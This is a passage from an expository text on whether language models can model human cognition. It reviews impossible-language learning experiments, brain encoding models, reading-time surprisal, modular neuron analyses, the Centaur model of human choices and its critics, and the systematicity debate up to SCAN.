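Another way to look for a shared principle is to ask what a learner finds difficult. If people are born with a bias towards certain grammars, other grammars should be hard or impossible for them to learn. The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine, in *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), that it makes no sense to call people hardwired to learn some things unless they are also "hardwired not to learn other things". A language model that learned every kind of language equally well would lack that bias, while one that struggled with the same languages as people might share it.

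In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim that the models show no such difference. They wrote programs that turned the BabyLM text into various unnatural versions of English. The table shows what some of these programs do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". Each word counts as one token, as does the full stop.

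| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | very his bookshelf . He messy cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | messy . his He bookshelf cleans very |
| Local shuffle | The same rearrangement for each group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy . |
| Even and odd | Every other word, then the rest | He his messy . cleans very bookshelf |
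| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed marker (#) runs backwards | He cleans his # . bookshelf messy very |
| Word counting | A marker for a singular verb (S) goes four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The researchers trained GPT-2 five times on each version, with different random starting weights each time. At intervals during training, they measured its *perplexity* on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The model's *learning curve* plots perplexity against training time, and it falls faster and to a lower level for a language the model learns more easily.

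After about 500 training steps, the perplexity curves had clearly separated, with the random shuffle highest, the fixed shuffles next, and English lowest. For the word-counting version, Kallini and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a control model trained on a version that put the marker directly after the verb. Ungrammatical sentences raised the loss more in the control model, so GPT-2 had learned the counting rule less firmly. But when the researchers intervened on GPT-2's internal activity, they found that it had still developed an orderly method for placing the marker.

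The random shuffle is poor evidence of a humanlike bias, because no learner could do well on it. Seven different tokens can be arranged in 5,040 orders, and nothing in the text indicates which order will be used. This alone can multiply a perfect predictor's perplexity by up to 5,040^(1/7), or about 3.4. The fixed shuffle is a better test, because anyone who knew the scheme could recover the English sentence. A perfect predictor would therefore do as well overall as on the original English, so GPT-2's difficulty with the fixed shuffle comes from GPT-2 itself. Even so, almost any learner would have a lot to learn, because the scheme uses a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length.

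### Counting words or finding constituents

The counting rule is the most interesting of the set because linguists agree that no human language has one like it. But Hunter argues in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) that the experiment should have compared it with a rule based on constituency, the grouping of words into phrases.

Linguists claim that human languages link separated words through constituents and never by counting. Hunter illustrates this with agreement. In "The gifts from the man win", the verb agrees with the second word, and in "The man's gifts win" it agrees with the third. No rule that counts words can cover both sentences, but "agree with the main noun of the subject" does. The control language in the experiment, however, put the marker right after the verb, so GPT-2 may have done worse on the counting version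 just because the marker was further away.

For a fair test, Hunter suggests comparing the counting language with one in which the marker comes right after the verb's object. The marker is then two words after the verb in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" and one word after it in "He clean it S with a big red broom". The counting language would put the marker four words after the verb in both sentences, even if that split a phrase, as in "He clean it with a big S red broom". If a model learned the object-based language more easily, it would have the bias that linguists attribute to people. Building the object-based language takes some work, because linguists disagree about where the object ends in phrases like "look up the number".

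Hunter's objection is correct, and it removes the main reason to think the result supports a humanlike grammar bias. It does not show how the comparison he suggests would turn out.

### Results in other languages

*Anything Goes?* (2025) extends the method from English to other languages and finds that GPT-2 usually learns the real language more easily than its impossible versions. But Leivada and colleagues point out that one impossible version of Italian had a lower perplexity than Italian itself.

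In October 2025 a larger test found no boundary between real and altered languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language had the lower average learning curve, meaning it was easier to learn, in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where 27 would be expected by chance. In most cases the two curves almost coincided. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but full reversal and swapping each sentence's first and third words made seven of the nine no harder, or even easier.

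They also found that the choice of language affected GPT-2's perplexity more than the alterations did. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder for GPT-2 than every impossible version of the other seven languages, so a single perplexity threshold can't separate human languages from impossible ones.

Some of these null results are less surprising than they look. Swapping two words leaves most of a long sentence unchanged, so a model could have trouble with that one rule and its average prediction error over a whole text would hardly change. Reversal keeps every word at the same distance from its neighbours, and a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. Ziv and colleagues also divided the text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used other training settings, which they admit could have affected the learning curves. They argue that if ease of learning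 explains which languages exist, it shouldn't depend on such details, which seems fair.

Reversed English shows how much the details matter. In the study by Ziv and colleagues, GPT-2 learned it slightly more easily than normal English. In Wang and Ma's *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), it was much harder to learn than normal English, with a loss up to 2.25 times as high. Wang and Ma also tested a rule that placed the word for negation according to whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. On the BabyLM text, this was almost as easy to learn as natural English. An older kind of network, the LSTM, performed similarly on all the versions. Wang and Ma trained each model only once per condition, so their results are weak evidence on their own.

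### What the failures and successes can prove

In their November 2025 review, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell argue that this whole body of work supports Chomsky. They had begun it in 2020, when they found that an older type of network easily learned agreement even in partly reversed English. According to their review, the impossible languages that language models have difficulty learning are random or simply more complex. The models learn several structured impossible languages about as easily as real ones, including the partly reversed English that Kallini and colleagues created.

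Bowers and Mitchell think it means nothing that GPT-2 does badly on some languages, because the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that any learner will. But they think a model that easily learns a language people can't learn is the wrong model of people.

The reasoning about success is sound if people really can't learn the language in question, but the reasoning about failure goes too far. The theorem guarantees that a learner will fail somewhere, but not where. If a model's failures closely matched people's across many different rules, the match would be hard to explain by chance, though the present results don't come close to showing one.

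*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, December 2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, makes a less ambitious case for the method, one that no longer depends on whether current models pass. It proposes a cycle in which researchers collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages, train models on matched pairs, work out which biases would explain the results, then change the model and try again. For example, current models can recall long stretches of text almost perfectly, which people can't, so a model with a weaker memory might find distant connections harder and behave more like people. Following Hunter's suggestion, Kallini and Potts also ask which kinds of model would learn the constituent rule more easily than the counting rule.

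This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about people. Their further hope that models could one day help decide which languages are possible risks circularity. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it rejects the languages on a linguists' list, its results will partly reflect that list. The cycle needs independent evidence from people.

### How little is known about people

That evidence is thin, for reasons Kallini and Potts explain. The languages that exist reflect migration, conquest and contact as well as what people can learn, so a type of language may be missing even though people could learn it. Adults can learn small artificial languages in a laboratory, but they bring habits from their own language. The decisive experiment would be to raise children with only an impossible language, which would be deeply unethical.

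*Anything Goes?* concedes that there is no direct evidence that people can't learn the unusual word orders it tests, such as putting the adjective before the number and "the" after it. The indirect evidence is that features common across the world's languages tend to be easier for people to learn in experiments. This supports a bias that makes some grammars harder to learn, but not a sharp line between possible and impossible grammars.

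Bolhuis and colleagues cite brain scans instead. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and others, German speakers learned some real rules of Italian or Japanese and some invented ones based on word positions. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased over time only for the real rules. This is probably the best human evidence of a difference between the two kinds of rule. But the participants were adults who already had a language, and a child might still be able to learn a rule that the brain handles differently.

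Behavioural experiments have a similar problem. Hunter accepts that people may learn a simple counting rule in a laboratory, perhaps by treating it as a puzzle rather than as part of a language. If so, their success would not refute the claim that such rules lie outside the human capacity for language. This makes the claim difficult to test on people, and without a human result for comparison, a model's success on the same rule can't show that the model learns differently from people.

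## Predicting brain activity and human choices

Researchers have also used a language model's internal activity, rather than its output, to predict activity in people's brains. Others have trained a language model to predict which option a person in a psychology experiment will choose. Both kinds of prediction can be quite accurate. But a match may mean little, because systems that work differently can produce the same results, so much of the dispute is about what simpler systems can predict.

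### How an encoding model works

An *encoding model* is a statistical model that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's internal activity. In a typical experiment, people read several hundred sentences in an MRI scanner. The scanner tracks the flow of oxygen-rich blood, which shows which parts of the brain were active a few seconds earlier. Each sentence produces one number for every small region of the brain.

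The researchers then run the same sentences through a language model and record the activity of one layer. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, this comes to 1,600 numbers per sentence, h₁, h₂ and so on. A regression finds the coefficients b that best turn these numbers into a region's response:

predicted response = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + …

The language model's weights don't change. With 1,600 coefficients and only a few hundred sentences, the regression could reproduce any responses perfectly, even random noise. Researchers therefore penalise large coefficients and test the fit on held-out sentences. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to those sentences.

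Brain recordings are noisy, and a person who reads a sentence twice won't produce the same signal again. Researchers estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could be expected to reach given this noise. One way is to measure how well other people's recordings predict this person's. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.3 and the model reaches 0.27, it scores 0.27 ÷ 0.3 = 90%. But a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the raw signal (0.27² = 0.073). A score near 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model predicts nearly everything the brain does.

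### The first results

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made this method prominent with *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021). They tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings from people who read sentences or listened to stories. On two of the sets, the best models came close to the noise ceiling. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, which suggested that the brain's language areas might be adapted for prediction too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that Schrimpf and colleagues were careful to call the models simplified approximations of some aspects of neural processing.

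Untrained models with random weights also predicted brain activity well above chance. This could mean that the transformer's design suits language even before training, or that the scores depended on something much simpler than language.

*Shared Computational Principles for Language Processing in Humans and Deep Language Models* (Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) argues more specifically that people and language models share three principles: both predict the next word, compare their prediction with the word that arrives, and represent words in context. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. Electrodes follow brain activity much faster than a scanner, so the researchers could examine activity before and after each word. Activity before a word began already carried information about that word,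 and activity afterwards reflected how surprising it was. GPT-2 represents a word with numbers that depend on the words before it, and these predicted the recordings better than numbers that stay the same for a word in every sentence.

People may well predict upcoming words, but brain activity that carries information about a word before it is heard isn't enough to show this, because neighbouring words depend on each other. Someone who has just heard "thank" will probably hear "you" next, so brain activity that reflects only "thank" still carries information about "you". In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same early signal in things that can't predict anything, including the sound of the speech itself.

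### What sentence length and position can predict

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three sets of recordings from the 2021 study. Idan Blank worked on both papers. In one experiment, people read passages of three or four sentences on a single topic. If researchers hold out sentences at random, the regression may be trained on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the third. The brain's signal changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar responses whatever their content. Feghhi and colleagues found that a feature recording only how close together in time the sentences came predicted brain responses better than the language models did.

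Holding out whole passages removes this problem. The researchers then compared the language models with two simple features, sentence length and position in the passage. Untrained models added nothing to what these features predicted, which explains why those models had scored surprisingly well. For the trained GPT-2 XL, length, position and a fixed list of numbers for each word's meaning together accounted for most of the fit. Word senses and sentence structure added a little more.

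To measure how much a language model adds to simple features, researchers fit the regression with the simple features alone and then with the model's activity as well. Suppose the simple features explain 8% of the variation in a region's response, the language model explains 10%, and the two together explain 11%. The language model scores higher than the simple features, but adding it to them explains only 3 percentage points more of the variation.

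Nima Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the criticism in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge from Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds* (2025), arguing that many published findings depend on how researchers split the data and on simple features such as position and the rate at which words arrive. Language models and brains do have things in common, such as responding to what words mean. But much simpler systems can also represent word meanings, so that part of the match is weak evidence that a language model understands sentences as people do.

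### Larger models and reading times

Reading times also test the idea that people and language models both predict words. People tend to slow down at unexpected words, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, −ln P(word), the same formula as a language model's loss. A word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. If each unit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds, readers should spend about 16 milliseconds longer on the second word.

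If people predicted words as language models do, models that were better at predicting words should also predict reading times more accurately. Among early models, this was often true. But *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler, 2023) found that among newer models, the larger ones predicted reading times less accurately. They had learned from so much text that they predicted names and other rare words much better than readers do, so they underestimated how much people slow down at those words. In another paper that year, Oh and Schuler reported that most models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and got worse from there.

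Image networks show a similar pattern: the ones that classify photographs most accurately are no longer the best at predicting activity in the visual cortex. In both cases, the later improvement seems to come partly from information that people don't use. The results are consistent with people and models both relying on prediction, but they count against a shared mechanism, because today's language models draw on more text than any person has read.

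### Better tests of the match

One reply to the critics is to use an encoding model to choose new sentences. In *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues fitted a GPT-2 XL encoding model to the responses of five people, then searched a large collection of text for sentences that should produce very strong or very weak activity in the brain's language areas. In new participants, the sentences chosen for strong activity produced nearly twice the response of ordinary sentences, while those chosen for weak activity produced almost none. This result is harder to attribute to a slowly changing signal or to a sentence's place in a passage. However, the model still predicts only how much the language areas respond, which depends a good deal on how surprising a sentence is.

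In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked language models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas grew mostly while the models were learning the rules of language, and was less closely related to their later gains in knowledge and reasoning. Once models became better than people at predicting words, further improvement no longer came with a closer match. This fits the reading-time results and suggests that the similarity between models and brains lies in fairly basic properties of language.

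Another approach is to look for better units of comparison inside the model. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divided a model's activity into many narrow features and grouped those that respond to similar tasks. The best grouping had 270 groups, and similar groups appeared in other models. Changing a group's activity usually changed the model's output in the way the group's description predicted. The groups also predicted people's brain activity as they processed natural language better than the model's ordinary activity did, especially in areas that combine information from several senses.

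The interventions show that the groups affect what the model does. Sun and colleagues offer the match with the brain only as a basis for comparison, "without implying biological equivalence".

### Language and thought in separate places

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two abilities that good language use can involve. *Formal competence* is knowing a language's words and grammar, while *functional competence* is using the language to reason and act in the world. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" contains a formal mistake, while "I put the ice in the oven to keep it cold" is grammatical but foolish.

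In people, formal and functional competence depend on different parts of the brain. Some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems or play chess. Brain scans also show that the language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to sums. Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models had become very good at formal competence while their functional competence remained patchy. Models have since improved a lot at reasoning, which raises the question of whether they also separate reasoning from language.

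In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They collected 46 tasks of four kinds: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each kind corresponds to a different network of areas in the human brain. Nobody designed these models to handle the four kinds of task in different parts of the model.

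Every task consisted of pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", or a story in which Ali wins a competition and one in which he loses. The researchers gave each unit in the model, which they call a neuron, a score for how much it contributes to the right answer:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect on the answer

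The last term is the slope, or how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.9 after "keys" and 0.1 after "key", and its slope is 0.5. Its score is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.4. A neuron with the same difference in activity but a slope of zero scores 0, because it detects the plural without affecting the verb.

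For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523 per model). They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons the tasks shared by the number in either set. To test whether the neurons for one task mattered for another, they replaced those neurons' activity during the second task with the activity the neurons would have had on the alternative problem, and measured how far accuracy fell.

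| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Overlap with same kind | Overlap with other kinds | Accuracy lost on same kind | Accuracy lost on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 2.5% |

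Tampering with the neurons for one task hurt performance on tasks of the same kind about ten times as much as on others. The effect was clearest for language. In one example, the researchers asked a model about a rubber band left in a hot car. With its language neurons switched off, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. It wrote fluent sentences but reached the wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were switched off instead.

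The averages make the separation look more even than it is. About two thirds of the same-kind pairs come from formal reasoning, which had the largest effect. Weighting each kind equally would reduce the average loss from 25.9% to 19%. The loss for social reasoning could be due to chance. Besides disabling neurons, the method feeds them a signal for the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons in one model to zero, accuracy on formal reasoning fell by 6.2% rather than 32.9%, although the damage was still concentrated in tasks of the same kind.

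The neurons are also less separate than the small overlaps suggest, because tasks of different kinds share many more of them than chance would produce. If two tasks each have 2,000 top neurons out of two million, they share about 457 at an overlap of 12.9% and about 117 at an overlap of 3%. Two random sets of that size would share about two. When the researchers widened the selection to the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% for tasks of the same kind and 10.2% for others, so most of the separation lies in a small number of very influential neurons.

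### Is it the reasoning or the wording?

Tasks of the same kind also use similar words, such as objects and materials in physical problems or people and feelings in social ones, which could produce the same pattern. Han and colleagues therefore ran the whole analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which represents roughly what such words mean but can't solve the reasoning problems. It got both problems in a pair right 77% of the time for language but less than 10% for each kind of reasoning, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

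The comparison suggests that the finer separation depends on being able to solve the problems. But GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both problems in a pair, so it barely distinguished between them. The scores depend on that difference, so GPT-2 would probably lack the pattern even if wording produced it in the larger models.

The researchers also tested more directly whether similar wording could explain the shared neurons. They measured the similarity of the tasks' wording in four ways and used each measure to sort the tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four kinds of task, the best wording measure scored 0.39, while sorting by shared neurons scored 0.78. Tasks of the same kind also shared more neurons than their wording could explain, though the excess was smallest with the measure based on the meaning of whole sentences. Part of the pattern could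 still come from format, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template. Overall, there is good evidence for some real separation between the kinds of task, especially between language and reasoning.

### Why two systems might end up alike

Han and colleagues compare their result with wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats. When unrelated animals end up with the same feature, biologists suspect that the problem they faced favours it. A brain might keep its tasks apart to save energy, since fewer neurons then have to be active at once. Language models pay no such cost in training and still develop separate groups, so saving energy can't be necessary for this kind of organisation. (It may still be part of the reason brains have it.)

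Han and colleagues suggest that brains and language models may share a principle of organisation because both have to avoid interference between skills. If the same neurons handled grammar and arithmetic, improving one skill could damage the other. Backpropagation would favour weights that keep the two apart, and evolution or learning could favour the same arrangement in a brain.

The comparison with wings isn't perfect, because bats and birds evolved flight independently, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote. How people write about physics and feelings may reflect which brain networks handle each. The study also relied on earlier research for its human data. For many of the 46 tasks, nobody has scanned people performing them, and Han and colleagues call their matching of tasks to brain networks a set of well-motivated hypotheses. Scanning people on the same tasks would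 test whether the model's finer groupings also match those in the human brain.

### Centaur

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of experiment. One might describe how people learn from rewards and another how they judge risks, but neither can do both. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all kinds of experiment with a single language model, Centaur.

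The researchers collected 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. A typical transcript describes the task, then lists what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict which keys people pressed. They left its original weights unchanged and trained a set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training counted only errors in predicting the human choices and took about five days on one chip.

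Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the people in each experiment for testing. On these people's choices, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the psychologists' specialised models. The loss is again −ln P, so e^(−loss) gives the typical probability a model assigned to the choice a person actually made. This was 0.64 for Centaur and 0.57 for the specialised models, while guessing between two options gives 0.5. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model, but it was still far from predicting people's choices reliably.

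To judge this lead fairly, we have to consider how the specialised models are normally used. Psychologists usually fit them to one person at a time, then predict that person's other choices, but here they had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Centaur also had to predict new people's choices, but it could read each person's earlier choices and adapt its predictions as the session went on.

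### New stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. One was a new version of the *two-step task*, a game that psychologists use to study planning. In the standard version, players choose between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. On the planet, the player picks an alien who may have treasure.

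Suppose a player takes ship A, lands on the planet that ship B usually visits, and finds treasure. A player who repeats what worked will take ship A again, while one who plans ahead will switch to ship B, which is more likely to reach that planet. If that planet seems worth 0.8 and the other one 0.2, ship B is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and ship A is worth 0.38. Most people mix the two strategies.

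The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment added a third option to a game that had only two in Centaur's training data. A third experiment used questions based on the logical reasoning part of the American law school admission test. The table gives the loss on each experiment, with the typical probability in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
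|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.57) |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| A third option | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | – |

The first two new experiments are good evidence that Centaur learned something more general than the original stories. The last one is less impressive because Centaur did better than Llama but may not have done better than guessing. Questions on the real test have five options, and if the experiment's questions did too, giving every option the same probability would have produced a loss of 1.61.

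Centaur could also predict how long people took to respond. Under Hick's law, people take longer when they are more uncertain between options, so Binz and colleagues used the spread of Centaur's choice probabilities to measure uncertainty. This measure explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that the measure is calculated from the choice probabilities, so the result mostly repeats the earlier finding that Centaur predicts choices well. The result also doesn't mean that Centaur itself takes longer over the questions people find difficult.

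### Predicting people without reading the task

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) asked whether Centaur needs to understand an experiment to predict what people do in it. They took the four experiments that Centaur had predicted best and, in one test, removed the instructions. In another, they removed everything except the record of people's key presses. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J.

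Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four experiments when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the list of key presses. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial patterns in the data instead of understanding the task. But they also reported that it predicted people's choices better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the context.

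Past choices can help predict a person's next choice even without any information about the experiment. Suppose a person repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A model that always gives the previous choice a probability of 0.8, without using any information about rewards or the rest of the task, has an average loss of 0.50. This is lower than the specialised models' average of 0.56 across all the experiments.

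The results with misleading instructions are weaker evidence than the results with missing ones. The misleading instructions said to choose J, but the record that followed showed a person pressing various keys, so that person clearly wasn't obeying them. Centaur is meant to predict the person's choices, and a good forecaster would have ignored the instructions too. Still, a model can do surprisingly well at these experiments without using the information that psychologists designed them around.

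### When Centaur plays by itself

A stricter test is to let the model make its own choices and see whether it behaves like a participant. A model that only repeats the previous choice can predict people well, because it is given their real previous choice at each step. When it is given its own previous choice instead, it tends to get stuck on one option.

Binz and colleagues ran such tests on Centaur and reported good results. In the horizon task, people choose repeatedly between two options and have either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar option first makes more sense when more choices remain. Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and appeared to explore about as much. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players planned ahead, some repeated what had worked, and others did both, much as people do.

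Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reached a different conclusion about the same horizon task. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played alone, it did not respond to the number of choices left or improve over a long game the way people do. An average score can hide such differences, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Binz and colleagues also reported humanlike exploration, so the two results still conflict on that point.

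The researchers found a larger problem in a game where one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. People usually notice after several trials and change their choice. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Llama, which lacked Centaur's fine-tuning on people's choices, predicted choices less well but switched more realistically. The researchers compared both with a simple learning model that imitates people, not with new human participants. The fine-tuning had apparently made Centaur better at predicting the next key press but worse at learning the game.

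Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, in which players work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of correct ones. A specialised model predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

### Memory without human limits

Jeffrey Bowers, who led the criticism of vision models, has also criticised Centaur. In July 2025, *Science* reported that he and his colleagues had tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* adds that Centaur's reaction times were very different from people's.

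The memory result shows how Centaur can predict people without working like them. A person in an experiment has to remember what happened earlier, while Centaur has the whole session in its input and can use any part of it. Forgetting affects people's choices, so Centaur may have learned to predict some of its effects. But Centaur doesn't have human memory limits, so it doesn't behave like a person on tests that depend on them.

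In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues argue that Binz and colleagues never tested Centaur severely enough to find out which psychological effects it reproduces. They also think that even a model that behaved like a human would not explain much. A psychologist who wants to know why people forget learns little from a network that forgets for unknown reasons. Bowers and his colleagues do consider the collection of experiments valuable, and they do not dispute that Centaur predicts behaviour in many of them well.

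*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tries to show that even this success is not special. The researchers gave five general-purpose language models information about the rewards in the two-step task and estimated each model's loss from repeated answers. The losses ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51 on the magic-carpet version. The researchers call the comparison descriptive because they measured probabilities differently.

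When they removed information about the current trial's reward, the loss of the two models they tested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.693 that a coin toss would give. In the sessions given to Centaur, each reward appears only after the choice it has to predict. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary language models can match Centaur on equal terms.

### Centaur and the brain

Binz and colleagues also fitted encoding models that used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of people who played the two-step task or read sentences. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's, although Centaur was not trained on brain data. The best correlation for the two-step task was about 0.37.

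LAPITHS had general-purpose models generate a number for the activity of each of 14 brain regions at every decision. These numbers had an average correlation of up to 0.93 with the human scans, but the models had been given an example of such a pattern. If some regions are always more active than others, a model can score well by repeating that order for every decision. Centaur's score measured how well it predicted changes in one region's activity from moment to moment, which is harder. The high correlations therefore don't refute Centaur's result, though they do show that such scores need to be compared carefully.

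Even so, Centaur's improvement over Llama is limited evidence of a humanlike process. Fine-tuning taught Centaur which events in the game matter to people, such as a reward or an unexpected planet, and those events also affect brain activity.

### Using a forecast to find an explanation

Binz and colleagues use Centaur to improve models that people can understand, which partly answers the complaint that Centaur explains nothing. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how they start with a simple model of one experiment and refine it step by step until it predicts people's choices almost as well as Centaur does. They examine the choices that Centaur predicts well and the simple model doesn't, since these probably follow a pattern the simple model has missed. Choices that neither model can predict may just be random.

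In one example from the original article, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. The first simple model assumed that people followed either the majority of the experts or the single best one. After examining its errors, the researchers arrived at a model in which people weigh the two together. Sun and colleagues have since used patterns inside language models in a similar way to refine the standard model of the two-step task, and the refined model predicted unseen choices better.

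In this approach, the simple model provides the explanation, and Centaur only shows how much is left to explain. Centaur doesn't have to think like a person to do this, so the objection about 256 digits is much weaker. Liu and Ding's results matter more. If Centaur predicts some choices only because people tend to press the same key twice, researchers guided by its predictions will learn about that habit, which may have little to do with the ability they meant to study.

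## Recombining known parts and inferring rules

People understand most sentences the first time they hear or read them, because they know the words and how words combine. Since 1988, researchers have disputed whether neural networks can do the same. That year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that nothing in a network's design ensures that it will.

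### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn began by observing that mental abilities come in related groups. A native speaker who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", whereas a tourist who memorises sentences from a phrasebook might know only one of them. They called this property *systematicity*. AI researchers now test for *systematic generalisation*, which means understanding new combinations of known parts.

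They explained this by proposing that thoughts consist of symbols, much as sentences consist of words. The thought that John loves Mary has a part for John, a part for Mary and a part for loving, and the arrangement of the parts determines who loves whom. A mind that can combine these parts into this thought can also combine them into the thought that Mary loves John. Philosophers call such a system a *language of thought*.

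A network doesn't have to contain parts like these. It could represent "John loves Mary" with one unit and "Mary loves John" with an unrelated one, and training could leave it able to handle only the first. Training could also produce a network that handles both, but its systematicity would then be a lucky result of the training data, whereas in people systematicity seems to hold without exception.

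Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers can build a symbol system out of network units, because simple units with the right connections can carry out any computation. In that case, they said, the symbols explain the thinking and the network is only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. Networks fail as a theory of the mind if they can't explain systematicity, and they are no alternative to a language of thought if they explain it by running one.

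The second half of the dilemma is a weaker objection to Bengio's premise than to the views Fodor and Pylyshyn were attacking. If a network started with random weights and learned from examples to manipulate symbols, that learning would explain where its symbols came from.

### From "jump" to "jump twice"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2017) tested the argument experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They wrote a language of commands, called SCAN, and trained networks to translate each command into a list of actions. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands.

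| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| walk twice | walk, walk |
| jump left | turn left, jump |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk |
| jump around right | turn right, jump, and the same three more times |

In the most informative test, the network trains on "walk twice", "run twice" and thousands of other commands, but on "jump" only by itself. It then has to carry out "jump twice". Someone who understands "twice" as "do it, then do it again" only needs to know what "jump" means to follow this command.

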